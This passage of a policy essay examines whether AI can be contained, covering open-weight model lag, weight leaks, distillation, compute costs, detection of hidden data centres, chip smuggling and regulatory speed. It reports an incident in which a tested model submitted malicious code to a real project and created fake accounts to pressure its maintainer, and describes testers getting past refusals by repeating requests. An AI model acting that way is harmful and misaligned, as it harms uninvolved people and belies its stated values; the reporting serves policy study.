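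Copying a model is even easier. Amazon Ergo, an open-weight model that Amazon released on 1 December 2026, has about 1.1 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 1.1 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Running the model is harder because the chips must hold all the weights in memory, but fourteen H100s, with 80 gigabytes each, would be enough. MIRI's draft agreement would let people keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored buildings, so even that very strict limit would not stop a small company from running Ergo.

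How much copying matters depends on what the first dangerous AI can do. If Yudkowsky's first-mover effect is real, copying makes little difference once the first AI passes the threshold. The more dangerous leak would be of a model just short of the threshold, because a careless group could push it past. If AI improves gradually, each new generation of copies lets more people do serious damage, and containment becomes a permanent problem.

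### How far open-weight models trail

The usual measure of the spread is how long a downloadable model takes to match the best model whose weights are secret. For each major open-weight release, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found the first day on which a closed model had scored as high. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It matched the score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026.

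Open models lag further behind the frontier on harder tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts them four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private figure is probably closer to the truth. For hacking, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings, gives six to seven months for October 2026.

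These figures all measure the lag from the day a closed model went on sale. Companies often have a model for some time before they sell it, so the lag from when the model was first built is longer.

A single number also hides large differences between skills. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's index when its weights came out. But it was well below the leaders in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by UK AISI and the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On a simulated attack on a company network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. When asked to turn known browser flaws into working attacks, it never got its own code to run on the target in 41 attempts, while the leaders did in about half. Still, Kimi K3 finished the network attack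 once in ten tries, days before anyone could download it.

In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a single gaming chip costing less than $2,500 could run models as good as the best in the world six to twelve months earlier. The practical lag may be somewhat longer, because small models are more often tuned to benchmarks. The chip could not have trained such a model in any reasonable time.

The developers of these models chose to publish them, so none of the models escaped. A government could have identified most of those developers in advance and forbidden the release, which is much easier than undoing a release. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which favours open models, reports that Washington debated a ban that summer and decided against it. An American ban would not have bound Moonshot.

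Weights have also leaked. In early 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights for anyone to download. Limits on training compute do nothing against theft, because a thief avoids the entire cost of training. Nobody can measure the lag for stolen weights, since spies keep their thefts secret, but the lag for open models is indirect evidence. If thieves regularly published the leading companies' best weights, that lag would be close to zero. It is several months, which suggests that the companies have kept their weights from people who would publish them. An intelligence service could still have stolen weights and kept them secret, which would not affect the lag.

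### Training on a rival's answers

A developer can also learn from a stronger model without having its weights, by sending it a very large number of questions and training its own model on the answers. This method is called distillation. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted over 16 million exchanges, 13 million by MiniMax and about 150,000 by DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

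Anthropic competes with all three and campaigns for limits on chip exports to China, so it has an interest in showing that Chinese progress depends on American models. Epoch AI's own rough estimate was that distillation might cut the compute a developer needs several-fold, though probably not tenfold. The savings shrink as the student model gets smaller. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, DeepSeek's R1 model scored 80 per cent. A student with 32 billion parameters that learned from R1 scored 73 per cent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 29 per cent.

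Distillation helps people catch up but does little to help them get ahead, because the student model learns only what the teacher model can already do. A company can also prevent rivals from distilling its best model by keeping it off the market. Published methods are harder to keep from rivals, but the leaders read them too, so publication does not necessarily narrow the gap.

### What DeepSeek spent

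DeepSeek released R1 with its weights in January 2025, 130 days after a closed model had reached the same level by Raschka's measure. Share prices of American technology companies fell sharply, partly because DeepSeek had published an estimate the month before that the final training run of V3, the model from which it made R1, cost about $5.6 million. The estimate assumed a rent of $2 an hour for each chip, and DeepSeek said in its report that it left out earlier research and experiments. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion, nearly 300 times as much.

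Both figures can be right, because they measure different things. The servers will be used for several models, so $1.6 billion is not the cost of R1 alone. But a new group trying to repeat DeepSeek's work from scratch would need something like DeepSeek's laboratory, with its researchers and failed experiments. A group that already knew the method could rent chips and pay something nearer the smaller sum. Anyone who only wanted to use R1 could download it for free.

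DeepSeek did save a lot of compute. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations and guesses that o1 took ten times as many. In December 2025 DeepSeek released V3.2, which took hardly more compute than R1 and scored 146 on Epoch AI's index. Grok 4 had scored 147 five months earlier with about 120 times the compute, but the margins of error are several points wide, and Grok 4's inefficiency makes DeepSeek look better by comparison. The best closed model at the time scored 153, which put DeepSeek about six months behind at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year.

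The DeepSeek case is good evidence that a well-equipped company can reproduce a frontier result cheaply and soon, but poor evidence that someone working in a garage could, because DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund that owned thousands of AI chips.

### How fast the price falls

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated from more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 2 to 22 months.

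Suppose that an AI costs $100 million to train, which only a rich company can afford, and that this cost halves every eight months. After three years, the cost would have halved four and a half times, to $4.4 million, which a start-up could afford. After six years, it would have halved nine times, to about $200,000. That is the price of six H100s, and a determined individual could afford it.

More recent estimates vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives an improvement of two- to sixfold a year, based on a 2024 study. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives about ninefold a year, with a range from 3 to 40, based on the models with the best algorithms. The highest figure is in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which is based on the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute so far.

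| Fall in the compute needed | $100 million after three years | After six years | Time to fall a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves every 22 months (slow end for Ho and colleagues) | $32 million | $10 million | 12 years |
| Halves every 8 months (their central estimate) | $4.4 million | $200,000 | 4.4 years |
| Ninefold a year (*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*) | $140,000 | $190 | 2.1 years |
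| Sixtyfold a year (MIRI) | $460 | less than a cent | 1.1 years |

The faster rates cannot last six years, since $190 would hardly pay for the disks that hold the training data. They may also partly reflect imitation, because a developer who trains on a stronger model's answers needs less compute, and that saving looks the same in data like these as one from a better algorithm.

Cheaper chips reduce these costs further. If each dollar buys 49 per cent more computing every year, as Epoch AI has found since 2023, the $4.4 million in the second row becomes $1.3 million and the $200,000 becomes about $18,000. Separately, the price of using a model to reach a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year, according to *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025). The paper attributes about threefold of that to algorithms, which is close to the eight-month rate.

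*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 per cent of the efficiency gains it measured or extrapolated for 2017 to 2023 to two changes, the switch to the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes save more compute in larger training runs, so a small project gains much less from them than the average rate of progress suggests. A cap on the size of training runs might therefore also slow measured algorithmic progress.

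Even at the moderate rates, inspectors would have to keep widening their search, because a smaller number of chips can be hidden in far more places. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 and would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024.

### Misuse without recall

A company that keeps its model's weights secret can monitor how people use the model, ban abusers, or withdraw it. AISI points out that developers permanently lose these options once they publish the weights. Some open models are trained to refuse harmful requests, but users can often remove this training. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, and the testers got past this by repeating the request a few times. CAISI (2026) found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 resisted trick prompts better than other Chinese open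 models, but noted that anyone who runs such a model on their own machine can get around its safeguards.

In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the criminals combined software that security teams use to test their own defences with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell access to closed models without the developers' knowledge.

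The developer of a closed model can close resellers' accounts, though not easily. Anthropic described one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at a time and replaced each one the company banned. Someone who has downloaded a model has no account to close. Once the weights are public, most of what a government can still do is advise organisations on protecting themselves, as the NCSC does in its post *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*.

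The NCSC also wrote that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses and that their tools gave them no ability a typical attacker would lack. It did not say how many of the attacks involved open models. Its account is therefore good evidence that nobody can recall a model, but weak evidence that this leads to catastrophe. Other tests suggest the harm could grow. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, another open-weight model, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

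AISI estimates that open models lag closed ones by four to seven months. It treats this lag as time for defenders to use the strongest models to find and fix weaknesses before most attackers have anything as good.

### How much time control of compute buys

The premise that nobody can contain software largely holds for AI that already exists. But an AI has to be built before it can be copied, and so far that has happened in very large data centres. Governments can delay a dangerous AI by controlling those data centres, and the figures above give a rough idea of how long.

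Suppose that a dangerous AI takes as much compute to train as Grok 4 did, about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and that governments have stopped all runs of that size. Suppose also that the largest run anyone can hide is 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which 16 H100s could finish in about two years. Training the AI in secret would then require a 500-fold improvement in efficiency. That would take six years if the compute needed halves every eight months, a little under three years if efficiency improves ninefold a year, and about eighteen months if it improves sixtyfold a year. At the slow end of Ho and colleagues' range, it would take more than sixteen years. Grok 4 has not proved to be that dangerous, so the true requirement is presumably higher. Each tenfold increase in the requirement adds about two years at the eight-month rate and about one year at the ninefold rate.

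The faster rates are probably too pessimistic for a world with a halt. They come from years when the leading companies kept enlarging their training runs, published some of their methods and sold access to their models. Anyone defying a halt would have no leading developer to imitate and little compute for experiments. They would have to invent something new, which is harder than the catching up that the sixtyfold figure measures.

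The opposing risk is that AI takes over the research on algorithms. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that this research is intellectual labour that developers may automate relatively early, in which case past rates of progress would be a poor guide to future ones. A halt on new training would leave today's open-weight models in circulation, and anyone defying the halt could use them for this research.

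## Whether restricted research can hide or move abroad

Someone defying a halt can hide the chips from inspectors or work in a country that has not joined. Kurzweil feared that research would go underground, while McGinnis worried about rival states, and both wrote as if evading a halt would be easy. The difficulty can now be estimated. A project that has to shrink to stay hidden, or buy its chips from smugglers, may finish years late or not at all.

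### What gives a large project away

The largest known AI data centre by power, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, draws 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI. That is about as much as 860,000 American homes use. Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, which the owner has to remove. Epoch AI's researchers look for cooling equipment, backup generators and substations in satellite pictures, and they search permits and other documents for the address.

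A single training run needs less power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the draw of 100,000 H100 chips at about 130 megawatts. At that rate, the 58,000 needed for a 100-day run of Grok 4's size would draw about 75 megawatts, enough for some 60,000 homes. A secret project also needs people to sell the chips, put up the building, connect the power and repair the machines, and any of them may reveal it. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* lists staff leaks among the common objections to the idea of a secret project, because the risk grows with the number of people who know.

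Research on algorithms leaves fewer traces than training does. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), such research is harder to detect than past secret weapons programmes because its only conspicuous inputs are chips and data centres, and it needs relatively few chips. A halt that also restricts this research, as MIRI's draft does, would depend heavily on informers and interviews.

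### How large a hidden project could be

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that a data centre stops standing out from other buildings below about 10,000 H100s, or 10 megawatts. A site that large usually has cooling towers or a big water-cooled plant, which look odd on a fairly small building. At 1,000 H100s, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or a supermarket. The paper relies on a test of a program that sorts satellite pictures, which recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed every one below.

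The table sets their findings beside the time each cluster would need for two known training runs, with the chips working at full speed.

| Size of site (in H100s) | Recognisable from outside, if nobody conceals it | Time to repeat GPT-4's training | Time for a run of Grok 4's size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Yes | 2 days | 2 months |
| 10,000 | Mostly | 3 weeks | 19 months |
| 1,000 | Much less often | 8 months | 16 years |
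| 100 | No | 6 years | 160 years |

Deliberate concealment makes detection harder. Koopmanschap and Barten thought a site of 100,000 H100s would be difficult to hide, but concluded that nobody could rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000. They used sales to estimate a rough upper limit on hidden chips. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten guessed that further tracing would leave about a million unaccounted for. Their figure of 10,000 rests on a single analysis, and they used only public information, so intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

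Electricity records reveal some sites that photographs do not. In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) calculated the electricity use of 16 H100s, about the most that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored. With cooling, they draw about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American households. Few businesses use power so steadily, so a site with its own meter would be easy to pick out. Utilities already find smaller loads. Sacramento's utility gave police the names of customers who averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts. In Canada, cannabis growers had been stealing power at up to 4,000 sites before BC Hydro cut electricity theft by more than 80 per cent.

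Where meter data is not enough, officials would have to visit. Parshall counted some 235,000 American premises that use enough electricity to mask 16 chips. He then estimated how many random visits a year would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one site of a covert network within two years. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a fifth of the number used for Grok 4, would need about 130 sites, and fewer than 3,000 visits a year would be enough. The American workplace safety agency makes about 30,000 a year. A run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations would need only 13 sites, so officials would have to make 24,000 visits a year. Larger runs are easier to catch because they need more sites, and finding one can expose the rest.

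The same calculation suggests that MIRI's lowest limits would be hard to enforce. A run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations needs only one or two of these sites, and random visits would have to cover most of the 235,000 premises to find them, so inspectors would need a tip-off. Parshall also assumed that inspectors never overlook a site they visit, that the project uses the public grid, and that the authorities can trust the meters. His method therefore helps a government police its own territory, but the United States could not use it to check on China.

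The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, considered a covert state project. In July 2026 it published *Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China regulate AI jointly. According to an estimate quoted by a reader in *Additional research for Plan A*, a Chinese effort that began diverting chips a year before the deal could acquire 0.1 to 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. That would be 20,000 to 280,000 H100s, based on the chips that existed at the end of 2025. The forecasters gave the range an 80 per cent chance of being right, but said that their intuitions differed and that they were still very uncertain.

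Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, reports the group's view that a hidden project with 1.5 per cent of world compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. But 280,000 H100s could finish a training run the size of Grok 4's in three weeks, so the forecast is hard to reconcile with the table unless dangerous AI needs far more compute than Grok 4 did. The forecast also depends on keeping better algorithms away from the project.

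Inspectors also have to find a violation in time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause during which countries keep adding chips. If the country that is behind secretly resumes work in month 12 of a 24-month pause, it takes 8.6 months to reach the level at which the leader stopped, so inspectors who discover the work ten months after it resumed are too late. Inspectors have less time as compute grows, so an inspection schedule fast enough for the first year may be too slow for the second.

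Hibbard claimed in 2003 that having to hide would hinder outlaw projects, and these estimates support his claim. Even 280,000 H100s is less than a sixth of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025, and 20,000 is about a hundredth. But Hibbard was comparing outlaws with a rich official project that kept working and was supposed to win. Under a halt there is no official project, so an outlaw project may still finish first, even if hiding slows it, as long as nobody finds it. His point therefore supports licensing more than a halt.

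### Chips for China

No government has banned advanced AI research, so there is no direct evidence of where it would go. The closest test is the American export controls that have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. This is a hard test of whether restrictions can work, because China is rich, has excellent researchers, and its government wants them to succeed.

Many chips have reached China anyway. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median would be about a third of all the AI compute in China, and a tenth of it would be enough for a training run of Grok 4's size in under 100 days. Indictments and press investigations alone point to nearly 300,000.

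Trade records support the estimate. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* interprets the gap as a likely sign of smuggling. The trade was still going on in September 2026, when Kondi's *Covert Compute* found Chinese universities among the likely buyers of restricted chips.

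Prosecutors have caught some of the smugglers. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. That sum would buy about 5,000 H100s, less than one per cent of Epoch AI's median estimate of the number smuggled.

Chinese companies can also rent chips that stay abroad. Grunewald (2026) reports in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that Megaspeed, a Singapore company with deep ties to China, bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and others. American investigators also suspect Megaspeed of smuggling. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely used chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. In November 2026, CBS News reported in *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most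 advanced chips* that two of Nvidia's customers in California had Chinese owners.

On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). This was the first time he had acknowledged the smuggling, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of putting national security at risk for profit and asked "why our government let him do that" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

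Whatever Nvidia knew, chip controls rely on sellers who lose money each time they refuse a customer, so a government has to check that they comply.

China cannot yet make enough chips of its own. Nvidia had 90 per cent of the Chinese market before the controls, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Huawei reportedly aimed to produce 400,000 Ascend chips in 2025, but many were defective, and several developers shared the supply. The United States also restricts the machines that Chinese chip factories need. Testimony from the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, puts Huawei's output in 2026 at 1 to 2 per cent of American AI computing capacity.

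ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives two estimates of the computing power available to Chinese developers, including smuggled chips and foreign cloud services. One analyst added up the supply and got 2.7 million H100s, and another worked from demand and got 2.8 million. The second analyst admitted that the agreement may be partly luck.

Chinese developers complain of a chip shortage. DeepSeek's chief executive said that his company had never been short of money and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". The Institute for Progress quotes this remark in *The H20 Problem* to argue for tighter controls. The executive was speaking about his own company, but he had little reason to exaggerate how well an American policy was working.

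### How much delay the controls caused

Chinese developers have stayed close to the frontier despite the controls. In May 2025 the security company Recorded Future (2025) estimated that Chinese models were three to six months behind American ones. In late 2026 the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were still three to seven months behind. By these measures, the gap has not closed or clearly widened.

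Chinese hardware is further behind than Chinese models. Horinger has 7 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity, which is a lag of about twenty months if the largest sites grow fivefold a year, as frontier training runs do. Chinese developers have presumably made up much of the difference through efficient engineering, published methods and distillation.

People who want tighter controls and people who want none can both cite this record. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) calls access to chips the most important ingredient of AI and wants the United States to keep its lead, from which Anthropic would profit. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* says the AI race has many losers and no winners. Nobody can observe what China would have built without the controls, which were never complete. According to the Institute for Progress, three Chinese firms ordered 1.3 million H20s, a weaker chip that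 Nvidia could still sell them, for over $16 billion. In December 2025 President Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200, an upgraded H100. The Institute for Progress noted that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters mainly used chips of that generation.

McGinnis was right that restrictions would not stop a determined state. But he expected prohibitions to be ineffective, and the restrictions have caused a chip shortage that China's leading developers complain about. China's lag of a few months also understates how much a chip shortage would slow a country that had no American models to learn from.

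China's developers could continue even if everyone else stopped. Together they would have about 2.7 million H100s, more compute than any single American developer used at the end of 2025. An American halt without China would therefore gain some time but leave a capable competitor still developing AI.

### Laws abroad

A developer who moves to China still faces regulation. Since August 2023, China's Interim Measures for generative AI have applied to companies that offer these services to the Chinese public. The companies must keep their services' output consistent with "core socialist values", and those whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. Other binding rules cover recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and, since September 2025, the labelling of AI-generated content.

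These rules do not cover much of the danger that worried the singularitarians. The Interim Measures exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so a laboratory that trained a dangerous model and kept it for internal use would largely fall outside them. China's rules for AI services constrain companies with customers but put few limits on research and training.

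A government can also stop a company from leaving. Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters to Singapore, and Beijing then blocked its sale to an American buyer. According to The Spectator Australia, Manus was one of several Chinese companies that had moved there partly to look less Chinese, and the decision in effect ended the practice. The case shows that AI companies relocate for political reasons, but it is poor evidence that safety rules drive them out.

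Western companies have more often responded to regulation by withholding products than by moving laboratories. In 2024 Meta kept some of its Llama models out of the European Union, blaming unpredictable regulators, and Apple delayed its AI features there, blaming competition law. When Italy's privacy regulator forced ChatGPT offline in 2023, OpenAI changed its privacy notices and controls and restored the service within a month. These cases concern access to customers, which a company cannot keep by moving its research. A strict limit on training would give companies a stronger reason to leave, but these cases can't show how many would.

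The company would also need chips in its new country. The offshore backups that Yudkowsky planned in 2000 would have protected his code, but frontier training now also requires a data centre, and most of the largest are in the United States. A country that wanted to be a refuge would need power, buildings and a supply of chips that American export rules might cut off.

### What an agreement would change

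China's government currently has little reason to help the United States catch smugglers. An agreement that bound both countries would give it one, because each government would want to show that it was not cheating. *Introducing Plan A* proposes that the two countries jointly control the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move them to data centres that both can inspect. Nearly all the factories that can make AI chips are in the two countries or in places that depend on one of them, so restricted research would have few other countries to move to.

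Sales records for chips already smuggled into China are false or missing, so American officials would start without knowing where several hundred thousand H100-equivalents were. China would have to declare these chips, which its companies acquired in breach of American law, and would presumably want a promise that nobody would be punished.

The AI Futures Project thinks China might plausibly agree, because it shares some of the fears about AI and is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position. The United States may refuse because it would lose its lead, which Scher and colleagues list among the costs of their own draft. An agreement might also not last. *Introducing Plan A* notes that the nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia held for decades before the last one expired in 2026, while the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years.

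The two governments have so far agreed on much less. In November 2024 they reached an understanding on the use of AI in the command of nuclear weapons. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) proposed building on it with official talks about military AI, but warned that the two sides disagreed about the role of the United Nations and which values the rules should reflect. Tsinghua CISS, a research centre in Beijing, and the Brookings Institution in Washington have held 14 rounds of unofficial discussions on AI and security since October 2019.

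Britain made a broader proposal on 30 November 2026, when the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact". According to the Prime Minister's Office, it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The United States and China both belong to the G20, so the compact could bring them into the same negotiations. Independent checks might also give inspectors useful practice. But the four subjects don't include limits on chips or training, so a country could accept all of them and still continue the AI race.

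## Whether regulators are too slow or too ignorant

Every plan for controlling AI, including Burnham's, depends on governments acting in time and understanding what they regulate. The singularitarians did not expect governments to do either. Goertzel and Pitt thought human-level AI would arrive before a treaty, and Yudkowsky thought a committee would make the wrong safeguards compulsory. Governments can delegate if they are slow and hire experts if they lack knowledge, but these remedies don't help when a government could act and prefers not to.

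### Five years to a European law

The European Union's AI Act is the best test of whether regulators are too slow, because it was the first comprehensive AI law anywhere. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted AI systems by the risk they pose in use. The Council and the Parliament later added the chapter on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note on the law's timetable. OpenAI released ChatGPT while the two bodies were still negotiating.

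The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began a year later. The European Commission could not enforce those duties until 2 August 2026, more than five years after it proposed the Act. At the fivefold yearly growth Epoch AI measured, the largest training runs would have become about 5,000 times as large in that time.

Rules for high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications, are taking longer still. They were due in August 2026 and will now start in December 2027, or in August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts and toys. The European Commission attributed the delay to two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, missing their deadline for the technical standards that companies would need. The law firm CMS also blames delays in setting up national authorities. Raposo, who thinks the Act regulates too much, wrote in *A Frozen Clock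 and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that Brussels had only given itself more time.

The amendment that postponed these rules passed much faster than the Act did. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. It also banned apps that make sexual images of people without their consent. The EU can evidently pass a binding AI rule in about eight months when a deadline is close and its members agree.

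The postponement has little effect on the dangers that worried the singularitarians. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* points out that the delay doesn't directly affect the Commission's powers over the developers of general-purpose models.

### How fast AI is moving

The best evidence on the current pace comes from METR, an independent evaluator of advanced AI. Between August and October 2026, a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on performance, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed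 about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI helping with the research.

The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. Outsiders also cannot check most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping competitors.

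If AI now improves twice as fast as it used to, the sixteen months by which the EU postponed its first high-risk rules will bring as much progress as 32 months once did. METR also measures a model's ability by how long the tasks it can complete would take a skilled person. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the figures, reports that this length once doubled every seven months and now doubles about every 3.5 months, a rate at which it grows about 24-fold in sixteen months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) acknowledged in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that even keeping track of this progress is becoming difficult.

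A law does not have to be updated every time these figures change if it gives officials powers that also cover future models. The Commission can now evaluate a model or order a developer to correct it without going back to Parliament. Even with these powers, officials could not act in time during a hard takeoff lasting hours. But the acceleration METR describes took place over about a year at a well-known company, which leaves time for officials who already have the powers to act. They may soon have less time, because METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration in the coming year.

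### What officials understand

Some governments have hired people who can examine AI models. Britain's AISI has tested leading models since 2023, often before their release. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, it reported finding ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested. But its experts needed about ten minutes to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to do the same with a model released six months later. Such results can help legislators judge whether safeguards are improving.

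AISI has also made a serious mistake. In July 2026 it tested the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI reported that no harm resulted, then replayed the scenario to find out why the model had acted this way. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* found that telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. When asked separately, the same model often answered that attacking would be harmful. AISI should have contained the test better, but its follow-up is useful evidence about whether an AI's behaviour matches the values it professes, a question that Yudkowsky thought officials could not even approach.

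The EU has fewer specialists for a larger job. Its AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, had 145 staff in July 2026, including 38 on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance (Soares 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission has asked for 38 more staff. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited by Lawfare, recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone. The AI Office can draw on some outside expertise, since METR gives it technical assistance.

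Outside experts get things wrong too. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. A regulator who followed the best advice available would also have underestimated the pace, so even better-informed officials would need rules that allow for surprises.

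Lawmakers have mostly avoided the mistake Yudkowsky predicted. The EU does not tell developers what goals to give AI. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists loss of human control among the risks that developers of the most advanced models must address, but the developers choose how. This approach is close to the reporting requirement Yudkowsky was willing to consider in 2008. The "kill switch" that some American lawmakers proposed in the summer of 2026 looks more like his example of Asimov's laws, because it would make one feature compulsory on the assumption that the AI will not get round it. But it is far easier for an inspector to test whether a company can shut down its servers than to test what an AI wants.

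### Compute thresholds in law

Lawmakers' errors about the technology are easiest to see in the numbers they have written into law.

| Law | Training compute | Main duties | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Assess and reduce severe risks; report serious incidents | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Report to the federal government | Issued October 2023, revoked January 2025 |
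| California's SB 53 | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents | From January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Similar to California's | From January 2027 |

In California the heaviest duties fall only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and New York's law has the same threshold.

Compute thresholds appealed to lawmakers because a developer can calculate a model's training compute before training begins. A threshold also avoids having to define AGI and exempts most small developers. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests using compute as an initial filter to identify models that need closer examination.

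That paper also mistakenly describes the thresholds as operations per second. The thresholds in the table count the total operations in a training run, so a developer can't escape them by using a slower machine for longer, as Hibbard's rule would have allowed. The American order also set a speed threshold, for cloud companies hosting clusters that could perform more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s.

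Any fixed threshold will cover more and more models as computing gets cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) counted about 30 public models above 10<sup>25</sup> operations in April 2025 and two above 10<sup>26</sup>. It forecast about 165 above the lower figure and 81 above the higher one by the end of 2028. With its present staff, the AI Office would then have more than four models for every member of its safety team.

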